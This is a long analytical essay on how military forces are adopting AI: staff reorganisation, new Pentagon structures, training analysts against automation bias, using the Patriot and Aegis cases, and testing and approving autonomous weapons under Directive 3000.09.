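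Still, other headquarters could copy two of the corps's practices. Its soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project by how well targeting worked rather than by whether the software met its milestones. Both practices require people who know what good targeting looks like.

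### Three ways to reorganise a staff

Most Western staffs still have separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that this Napoleonic structure is too slow. They want smaller staffs that work with AI agents, and propose "networked", "relational" and "adaptive" models for organising them. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, so both organisations stand to gain if the Pentagon accepts their argument.

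Smaller staffs could also be safer, because a headquarters with fewer people and radios is harder to detect. Headquarters have grown as forces took on air, space and information operations. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) shows an image of a brigade's electronic emissions in which the command posts appear bright red. An enemy with the right sensors could easily find them.

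But a small staff depends heavily on its software. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), which supports the change, warns that users without training tend to let models replace critical thinking. It also calls for more computing power and for tests of whether the staff can keep working under cyber and electronic attack. If an enemy cuts the connection, a staff of 20 loses the software it needs to do the work of a larger one. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, these proposals assume both that language models suit planning above the tactical level and that they can handle the art of war as well as the science. The science includes calculating fuel for a river crossing, and the art includes guessing whether the enemy commander will panic.

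US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, kept its staff and added technicians. During the Iran war, data specialists sat on the operations floor and built about 33 applications in two weeks, producing a first version of each within 24 hours of a request. One took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, a job that used to take staff four to five hours. The command's data chief told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that about half of the applications are still in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no independent report of the number. The drop may be a good sign, because it suggests that people stopped using tools that didn't help. A day is enough to try out a summary of cargo flights, but software that nominates targets needs much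 longer.

Army Cyber Command is adding AI agents that take on whole roles. Since April it has expanded from a few jobs, such as data engineer, to mapping an entire cyber protection team of agents. Its commander says the aim is to strengthen the workforce rather than replace it.

The last two arrangements are easier to reverse. A headquarters that adds software and keeps its people can compare their work for a year before deciding which posts it needs. Cutting the posts first would leave nobody to make the comparison, and training replacements would take years if the software performed poorly.

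### What junior analysts contribute

Junior posts would probably go first, because software is best at sorting, labelling and summarising. An agent that a Pentagon team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Much of this work is tedious, and losing it may not matter, since Cukor's analysts must have spent some of their time assembling data without learning anything new.

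Some routine work does teach people, though. An analyst who has looked at 5,000 vehicles knows what a normal market day looks like and notices when the stalls are empty. The doctrine directorate caught its model's error because it had an expert who had once been employed to do routine work. If one junior analyst in eight eventually becomes a senior one, a cell that needs five new seniors over ten years must employ 40 juniors in that time. If software reduces the juniors to ten, the cell will get one new senior, or perhaps two.

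A headquarters also loses conversations when staff put their questions to an AI instead of each other. The Army has a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about policy, so they don't have to ask experienced colleagues. This saves the colleagues time, but they stop hearing which rules confuse people. In targeting, a junior analyst's awkward question may be the only sign that something is wrong. It was an analyst who noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed.

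A force could keep some of this by having juniors work a sample of cases by hand, then compare their answers with the software's and discuss the differences with a senior analyst. If they work one case in ten this way, the force still saves most of the time. The sample would also be an independent check on the software.

### Central control or local initiative

Western doctrine generally tells commanders to explain their intent and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. AI could strengthen this approach by giving a captain the information and planning help that once required a large staff. It could also let a general monitor the captain closely and interfere.

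Whether decisions move up or down the chain of command depends partly on software settings that few people outside the headquarters see. Probasco notes that Maven can restrict data and change the screen according to a user's role. If a captain sees only her own area while a general sees everything, the general will tend to decide. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force experiments, says an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but can prepare one for the commander who does. Software that keeps suggesting combinations of air, space and cyber operations will therefore also send more decisions upwards, even if nobody intended to centralise them.

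Ukraine gives its brigades a lot of freedom in how they fight, while the government influences what they attack. The Delta system gives units a shared map on ordinary computers and tablets, and drone crews often find and attack targets without waiting for a distant headquarters. The government awards units points for strikes they can prove on video, and units exchange the points for equipment through an online market. Officials set the number of points for each kind of target, so they can change priorities quickly without issuing detailed orders. The points system has some of the weakness of McNamara's body count, because crews have less reason to spend a night on reconnaissance if it earns them few points.

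China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders rely heavily on what its officers and military academics write. These writers call the next form of warfare "intelligentised", and often have people set the commander's aims and machines do the calculations. Some describe flatter networks in which units coordinate directly, while others describe a central "command brain". The Chinese military press has also complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation or make decisions on their own. AI advice could help a weak officer act independently, but it could equally give his superiors, who share command with the Communist Party's political officers, a reason to stop relying on his judgement.

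Ukraine's methods come from units in combat, which take only weeks to drop what doesn't work. Chinese journal articles show what their writers hope for or fear, and shouldn't be read as descriptions of how Chinese brigades operate. The party's political incentives are clearer than the army's practice. A party that worries about its officers' loyalty will probably value software that lets it watch them, whatever its theorists write about initiative.

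### New organisations

The Pentagon is building two new structures, one for decisions and one for drones. The structure for decisions, the Agent Network, is the second of the Pentagon's seven pace-setting projects and began on 25 June 2026. The Pentagon's AI office leads it with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes a common network of agents that analyse data and recommend courses of action, starting with decision-making and "predictive targeting". Edwards (2026) writes in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that agents will scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and says that people will keep authority over targeting. A press search found no public update after September.

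A common network has a clear advantage over dozens of separate tools because engineers can correct an error once for everyone, but an error can also spread to every user. Agents that act as soon as intelligence changes come close to the April doctrine's description of AI initiating actions, even if they only present a commander with a new option.

Defence Secretary Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which deals with drones and robots, on 30 September. The project has a year to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, runs the project.

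In December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. Vincent obtained a memo dated 30 November that reports official approval of the command's mission and sets the next deadlines (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The project had until 4 December to send instructions to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. It is to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

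Accounts differ on whether a new combatant command needs legislation. Vincent writes that it does. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the wider budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a rival version with narrower purchasing powers and its own authority over operational testing. If no law passes, the defence secretary will probably delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. Meanwhile, the Army is setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and adding autonomous units to its aviation, armour, artillery and supply forces.

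A single command could stop four services from buying incompatible drones and learning the same lessons separately. It might also separate drone specialists from the infantry and pilots they are supposed to support. West and his deputy seem aware of this risk, and want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems. In an October letter that MeriTalk describes, they also promise that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. The letter gives no start date for operational testing. The results will be hard to trust if the organisers publish only the best system's score, as they did for DASH 3.

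## Training people to use AI and to work without it

A system's score also depends on the people who use it, and their number has grown quickly. Siegel reports that, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, the Pentagon gained about 1.42 million AI users in a year, a rise of 1,775 percent. That implies growth from about 80,000 users to 1.5 million. Training each of them for one day would take 1.5 million working days. Most will therefore get a short general course at best, and a force has to decide who needs more.

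### What each role has to learn

Suppose software recommends a strike on a warehouse that it labels as an arms store. Five people need different skills to deal with it:

- *The operator* runs the system. She has to know which mode it is in, what each command does in that mode and how to stop it.
- *The analyst* has to judge the warehouse from the pictures without the label. He also needs to know which buildings the software tends to confuse with arms stores, such as grain depots.
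- *The commander* can't check every picture. She has to know how many errors her staff usually catch, and to practise delaying a strike when their answers are poor.
- *The legal adviser* has to understand what a score of 94 percent does and doesn't establish, and to recognise when two reports that agree both come from one old database entry.
- *The senior civilian*, such as a minister or the official who accepts a system's risks, rarely looks at a single target. He has to read test results and ask which conditions the testers left out.

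They should also train together, because a lawyer who has never stopped a strike in an exercise will find it hard to stop a real one.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems are a good historical comparison because the two services used similar automation very differently. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, label them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and can fire without a further order while an operator watches. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the services instructed and trained their crews.

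By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because a crew has very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army had told crews not to use the automatic mode, Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars*. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is much less friendly traffic. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, writes that the Army came to trust the automatic mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and then reduced the crews' experience and training. An Army inquiry later criticised the remaining training as "rote drills".

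The Navy favoured its sailors' judgement over automation in the Aegis combat system. Several qualified people help to identify a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But it also told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it gave no correct reply and time was short, so distrusting the equipment didn't necessarily make them slower to fire.

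Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and a battery fired in self-defence. Both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams, died (*Algorithmic Fratricide*, Small Wars Journal, 2025). Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that targets would be checked again before any further shot.

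The next accident happened under this new rule. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead, and its pilot died. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley disagrees, because the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

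The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified several causes. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars. The software, displays and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce three errors in three million observations.

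The comparison shows that crews with similar equipment can have very different habits of trust, partly because of their doctrine and training. It doesn't show that the Navy's habits are safer. The crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing far more people than the two Patriot accidents did. But the death tolls don't give us accident rates, because nobody knows how often each kind of crew faced a similar choice. The accidents also happened 15 years apart, one at sea during a gun battle and the others on land.

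Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents largely to the way the armed forces buy and develop software, so poor training may not be the main cause. It also cites the destroyer *John McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. If Ding is right, extra training mostly teaches people to work around bad design. A better-trained Patriot crew would still have had poor identification equipment and few links to other radars, though it might have known what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

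The Army changed its training after 2003, and trainees now practise similar incidents and learn how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses had not become much longer, and that crews in tests still made this kind of mistake when events departed from the script.

### How skills fade

People can also lose skills they once had. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, which found that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied over 12 years. The briefing attributed the loss to training that focused on ballistic missiles, so automation was probably only part of the problem.

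In aviation the link to automation is more direct. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall, despite a warning. Discussing the crash, Kahn and colleagues describe a concern that Airbus's protective automation was eroding pilots' skills. Automation has made flying much safer, but it gives pilots less practice for the rare moments when they have to take over. One crash isn't enough to show how much skill this crew had lost, particularly since many other alarms made the situation hard to understand.

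*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions stop paying attention and eventually can't supervise the system. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry more about officers who never learn to make sense of a confused battle. They argue that commanders learn this by repeatedly making their own judgements, and that AI may take away much of that practice. Both arguments are plausible, but a force has to test its own people to find out whether and how quickly they lose a skill.

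A force can let some skills lapse, such as adding up fuel loads by hand, but it is worth protecting the skills people need to notice when a tool is wrong or to carry on when it stops working. Australian artillery units practise one of these skills as part of their normal work. A computer calculates the firing data, but soldiers must check the result by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire, according to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an Australian Army journal article. The check takes some time on every mission, but it keeps the soldiers in practice and can catch real errors.

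### A training sequence

A course for analysts could have four stages:

1. *Unaided.* Trainees judge targets from the raw pictures. Instructors record how many wrong targets they catch, how many valid ones they reject and how long they take. This gives a baseline, and ensures that trainees have the skill before they start to rely on a tool.
2. *With the tool.* Trainees give their own answer, see the software's answer and then decide. Instructors record all three, so they can tell whether the software helped.
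3. *With planted errors.* Instructors add wrong recommendations that look plausible. The main measures are the catch rate and needless overrides, which are correct recommendations that trainees reject.
4. *After the tool fails.* The software stops in the middle of a shift, without warning. Instructors also measure how long trainees take to notice and to make their next correct decision.

The fourth stage should include partial failures, such as a map that has stopped updating. These are harder to notice than a blank screen because the map can still look normal. Hawley warns that simulators rarely prepare people for extreme situations, so instructors should keep adding what he calls "tough cases" instead of repeating last year's.

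Commanders and planners need a slightly different version. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that reliability is a good basis for trusting software that identifies vehicles, because someone can, at least in principle, check each label. Reliability is harder to apply to a language model that writes plans, because a planning problem may have no single right answer. The planted errors therefore have to be definite, such as a route that sends tanks over a bridge too weak to hold them.

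Here is an invented scorecard for one analyst, who judged 100 proposed targets at each stage:

| Stage | Wrong targets caught | Valid targets rejected | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 minutes |
| With the tool | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 95 (4%) | 2 minutes |
| With planted errors | 9 of 20 (45%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2 minutes |
| After the tool fails | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 8 minutes |

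In the second stage, the analyst works three times as fast with the tool and rejects fewer valid targets, but the list contains only five errors, which is too few to measure her catch rate. On a list with 20 errors, she catches nine, compared with 14 when she worked alone. Either the labels mislead her or she is going too fast. Her instructor can find out which by repeating the test at six minutes per target. If she catches about 14 again, the pace was the problem.

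Her result after the failure is worse than her baseline, which might mean her skill is fading. With only 20 errors, though, each catch rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. If ten analysts show the same drop, from 140 catches out of 200 to 110, chance is a much less likely explanation. The drop could also come from the confusion of taking over halfway through a shift. Repeating the unaided test every six months would help to distinguish that confusion from fading skill.

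A unit can't use published research to estimate how often its people will catch AI errors, because the results vary too much. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. In the aircraft survey by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for comparable members of the public. Only about half of the trials included wrong advice, so when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

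The same survey shows why instructors should record the trainee's first answer. Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. Since correct advice appeared in only about half of the trials, this would mean that cadets rejected it nearly nine times in ten. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. A scorecard that counted these cases as needless overrides would overstate how often trainees reject good advice.

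### Confidence and suspicion

Too much practice with errors planted in an AI tool's recommendations could teach soldiers to distrust tools that work. If one recommendation in five is wrong in training but only one in fifty is wrong on duty, soldiers will start duty too suspicious of the tool. Some sessions should therefore contain no planted errors, and trainees shouldn't know which sessions those are.

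Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, wants military education to give people "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt" in AI. He expects most future American operations to have poor connections or none, because enemies will use jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. AI could keep tracking a target after losing contact with its operator, or help a unit piece together an incomplete picture. A soldier who has only learned to doubt such a tool may switch it off when it would help most. The report was written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with support from several defence and AI companies. The Council says it keeps control of the content.

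Patriot's record supports part of this argument. In 2003 its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did damage. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once.

But good experiences with a system can also lead people to trust it too much. Daniels looks to the carmaker Tesla, among others, for lessons in winning users' trust, while Kahn and colleagues use it as a warning. Tesla's president tested its Autopilot in 2016 and admitted that he had missed exits because he was busy with emails and calls. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had made hundreds of smooth journeys with it, had been watching a film.

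Daniels is right about the aim, and the West Point survey suggests that people can achieve it. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when they read that it was still in testing. Comparable members of the public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. Units should therefore give users test results for each task and condition, such as "96 percent correct by day, 71 percent in fog," which are more useful to an analyst than an instruction to trust the system or be careful with it.

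### Courses and career fields

In June 2026 the White House ordered a national security AI curriculum, which was due on 3 October. People who know only a little about AI may rely on it too much. The curriculum will therefore be more useful if even the basic course includes wrong answers for trainees to find, and if people who handle targets go on to practise without the software.

West Point teaches all its cadets core skills in working with AI, whatever their main subject. The proposal for the US Army's Command and General Staff College would make AI wargames the default from the 2026–27 academic year. According to Delaporte, it would teach every mid-career officer to build agents that search Army data, to write instructions that keep a model within doctrine, and to check and override its output quickly. These skills are useful, but they don't include planning without the model. The college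 could add that by switching the software off halfway through one wargame in four.

The Australian Army now treats technical literacy as essential to soldiering. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* proposes that training also deliberately expose officers to plausible but flawed advice, much as in the third stage above. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that Western military academies have officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging one another's plans and keep a way of working without computers. There are no results given for these proposals from academies that have tried them.

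New specialist jobs are appearing too. Trials by AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, introduced an "AI officer" who supervises algorithms' decisions during operations. Research at Finland's National Defence University recommends such specialists, supported by basic knowledge of AI among all military leaders. Without that knowledge, other officers may leave every doubt about the software to the specialist, who may know little about fields such as warehousing. The Pentagon had also hired several hundred recent graduates for AI work by May 2026, and they will need to learn what good targeting looks like.

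Personnel rules can undo much of this training. Hawley found that the Army's routine postings took Patriot operators out of hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient. A career field for AI should let analysts who have learned to recognise the software's mistakes stay in the job and still be promoted.

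## Testing and approving systems before use

Analysts usually learn to recognise a system's mistakes on duty, after it has made them. Testers try to find those mistakes before the system is used, and an official then has to decide whether the remaining ones are tolerable. The most detailed public American procedure for that decision is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs weapons and leaves out much of the software that helps people make decisions.

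### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The sponsor of a new weapon has to work through five questions:

1. *Does the directive cover it?* It excludes cyber tools, unarmed drones, mines, munitions that are unguided or that an operator steers by hand, and anything that isn't a weapon system.
2. *Does a person choose the targets?* A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It needs no senior review.
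3. *Is it exempt for another reason?* A weapon under an operator's supervision may select equipment, but not people, to defend a base, a crewed vehicle or a deployed drone. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt.
4. *Does an earlier approval cover it?* A variant needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved.
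5. *If none of these applies, will senior officials approve it?* They have to do so twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

A warship's automatic missile defence is exempt under the third question. A drone that searches ten kilometres of road for any missile launcher needs both reviews, because "any launcher" is too broad to count as an operator's selection. The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not all tanks of one model.

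In a harder case that Tan describes, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it hunted for them one by one. Other weapons can complete an attack alone, but the force using them requires an operator's consent. Their classification depends on how the force intends to use them. The service that wants the weapon initially decides whether to submit it for review, and a working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise if the service asks.

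The two reviews examine different evidence:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design would allow it | Trials have demonstrated it, with the real screens, training and doctrine |
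| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | Results, and proof that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The design must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop and ask an operator.

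The weak point of this list is that it contains no figures. Testing must give "sufficient confidence", and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. Two groups of officials could both follow the procedure even if one accepted one wrong target in a hundred and the other insisted on one in ten thousand.

The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that autonomous capabilities under the directive have always had a person in the loop. The 2023 text is looser, since it calls for appropriate levels of human judgment and sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator. Tan found no report that the United States has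 deployed such a weapon for offensive use, and no official statement ruling it out.

### Waivers

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. The waiver covers the senior review and its list of evidence. The duties to test the weapon and examine its legality appear elsewhere in the directive, so they should still apply, but the senior officials would no longer check that anyone had carried them out.

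The directive doesn't require waivers to expire or the deputy secretary to assess the risk in writing. Congress has partly made up for this. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. According to a summary from ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the notice is due within 30 days and must describe the system, the reason and the expected duration. It may include a classified annex, so the public may learn little from it. Until the end of 2029, Congress also receives a yearly report on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

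### The update due in September

The president ordered an updated directive by 3 September 2026. Searches up to early December found no new text and no announcement that the Pentagon had issued one, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed. The 2023 version remains the latest public one.

The silence is weak evidence that the directive has not been updated. The Pentagon announced the last revision in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which presented it as a sign of transparency. But Bloomberg found that the present leadership revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The defence committees in Congress should know more than outsiders, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

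In its order, the White House asked for a text that respects the chain of command, supports "deliberate adoption" and is reviewed every year, but it did not name any safeguard to add or remove. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth over the summer to ask what the drafters were considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions to use force into law. A Senate bill would do some of this, write parts of the directive's testing procedure into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

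### Why a targeting tool can fall outside the directive

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A missile with a vision model that points out possible targets to the operator counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs no senior approval, but it must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If engineers put the same model into an analyst's software instead, the directive may not apply at all. Yet the analyst's software can do more damage, because one wrong entry on a target list can send any aircraft in the region to the wrong building.

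NSPM-11's general duty to test still applies to such software, but the standard test methods were not due until October, and officials may keep some of them classified. Britain's JSP 936 avoids the gap by covering AI throughout the defence ministry. Tan finds it unclear where AI agents fit in the American definitions and suggests that the update clarify this.

The simplest fix would be to apply the directive's testing rules to any software that identifies targets to attack. The requirements to test in realistic conditions and retest after changes would be easy to apply to these tools. Requiring three senior officials to sign off on every tool would be excessive, and they would probably sign without reading much.

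### Weapons legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but requires similar reviews as a matter of policy. Lawyers consider the weapon's expected use and ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The commander and the legal adviser still have to judge each strike.

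A lawyer can answer these questions for a rifle largely from its design. When a weapon recognises its own targets, the answer to the third question depends on how often it confuses a tank with a tractor, and where. The lawyer therefore needs test results, and the approval is reliable only to the extent that the tests match the conditions of the war.

Software also changes after approval. Suppose lawyers approve a drone in January that recognises tanks in a desert:

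- In March, engineers retrain it on more pictures of the same tanks. The directive requires "appropriate" tests to confirm that safety features still work.
- In June, the supplier replaces the underlying vision model. Lawyers should look again, because the directive also requires a legal review when a service modifies a weapon. The senior officials may have to as well, if the new algorithm differs substantially.
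- In September, the unit moves to snowy farmland. Nobody has touched the software, but this may be the most dangerous change of all, since the tests never included a tractor under snow.

The directive allows for the September problem by telling services to watch for changes in surroundings that call for more testing. It doesn't define how large a difference is "substantial", and small changes add up. If each of ten updates changes the drone's answer in 2 percent of cases, up to 20 percent of its answers could differ from those of the version the lawyers approved, even though no single update looked important. Testers should compare every update with the approved version as well as the previous one. The approval should also list the events that reopen it, such as a new sensor, region, class of target or underlying model.

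According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon now requires a record of models, versions and significant datasets for AI-written code, as part of the evidence that accompanies the software. A similar log for target-recognition models would let a lawyer see what has changed since the last review.

### The ten-day norm for counter-drone weapons

Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of systems that jam or shoot down drones. The announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, says lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review.

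Ten days may be enough to read a complete file on a jammer that resembles five earlier ones, but not to produce missing test data. The ten days start only when the file is complete, so much depends on who decides that it is. The ten-day limit does little harm if the lawyer can send a file back because nobody tested the jammer near a hospital, but if the sponsor decides, lawyers will end up approving files with gaps.

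Some of the memorandum's rules are sensible. Services must reuse one another's test results and may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Each obstacle to approval must have an owner and a deadline. Officials may grant temporary approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, which is better than having to choose between full approval and none.

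But the guidance makes refusing a request harder than approving one. An official who refuses has to sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a corrected copy dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither account mentions an equal duty to explain an approval. Under the correction, completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. That adviser will know the subject well, but works for the organisation responsible for getting the systems into use.

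This is a reasonable trade-off for most jammers, because drones have been appearing over American bases and jammers target equipment. It would be a poor model for weapons that select people or vehicles as targets, because wrongly approving one would do much more harm.

### How much testing is enough

In test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), testers run the system and collect results, and evaluators judge what the results mean. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job. If a contract asks for a detector that correctly labels 99 percent of tanks in clear photographs, a detector that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if it will have to work in fog.

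A simple calculation shows how much a clean record proves. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

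After 100 trials without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. A test range that can run 20 realistic trials a day would take 150 days to complete 3,000.

The result holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If they run 2,700 trials on clear days and 100 each on clear nights, foggy days and foggy nights, and see no failures, they can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that mix. For foggy nights alone they have only 100 trials, so the limit is 3 percent, which is thirty times higher. This gap matters because an enemy who learns that the system fails more often in fog will attack in fog.

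The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from a video of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause errors in the rest. Simulation can supply many trials cheaply and is good for finding failures, but if a simulator renders snow poorly, success in it is weak evidence that the system will work in real snow.

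Updates make the problem worse because, strictly speaking, each new version needs its own 3,000 trials. The January 2026 strategy calls for giving users the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, which would mean 100 trials a day. Testers can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If the two versions disagree on 40 of 3,000 cases, people need to look closely only at those 40 to see whether the update helped. The stored cases must be kept secret from the developers, or the next model may have learned the answers.

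The system that needs testing usually includes people as well as software. If reviewers are supposed to catch errors, the trials should include tired reviewers who have other targets waiting. Otherwise, the testers measure only the software and have to guess how well reviewers would catch its errors.

### What language models and agents add

Unlike a vision model that only labels pictures, a language model also receives a question, and its answer can depend on the wording. For example, an officer who asks for "the military vehicles in this report" implies that there are some, while the question "are any of these vehicles military?" leaves that open. Testers therefore need to try several phrasings of each case. Ten phrasings of 300 cases make 3,000 runs but only 300 independent cases. If the system made no errors, the test would support an upper limit of about 1 percent on its error rate for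 new cases, not 0.1 percent.

Testing agents also means testing long chains of actions. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 98 percent of the time. To keep the chain's failure rate below 1 in 1,000, each step would have to fail less than about once in 20,000 attempts. Showing that would take around 60,000 trials without a failure for each kind of step. Testing complete chains would take only about 3,000 trials, but those may miss a great deal, because an agent that chooses between two tools at each of 20 steps has more than a million possible paths.

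The directive's retesting rules fit such systems badly. They require extra tests for each new "operating state" (roughly, a mode the weapon can be in) and sometimes a full retest if the ways of moving between states change. Unlike a missile, an agent that writes its own plan doesn't have a short list of states, so testers have to restrict what it may do. For example, an agent that can search three databases and draft a request, but can't send one, has fewer ways to fail and is much easier to test.

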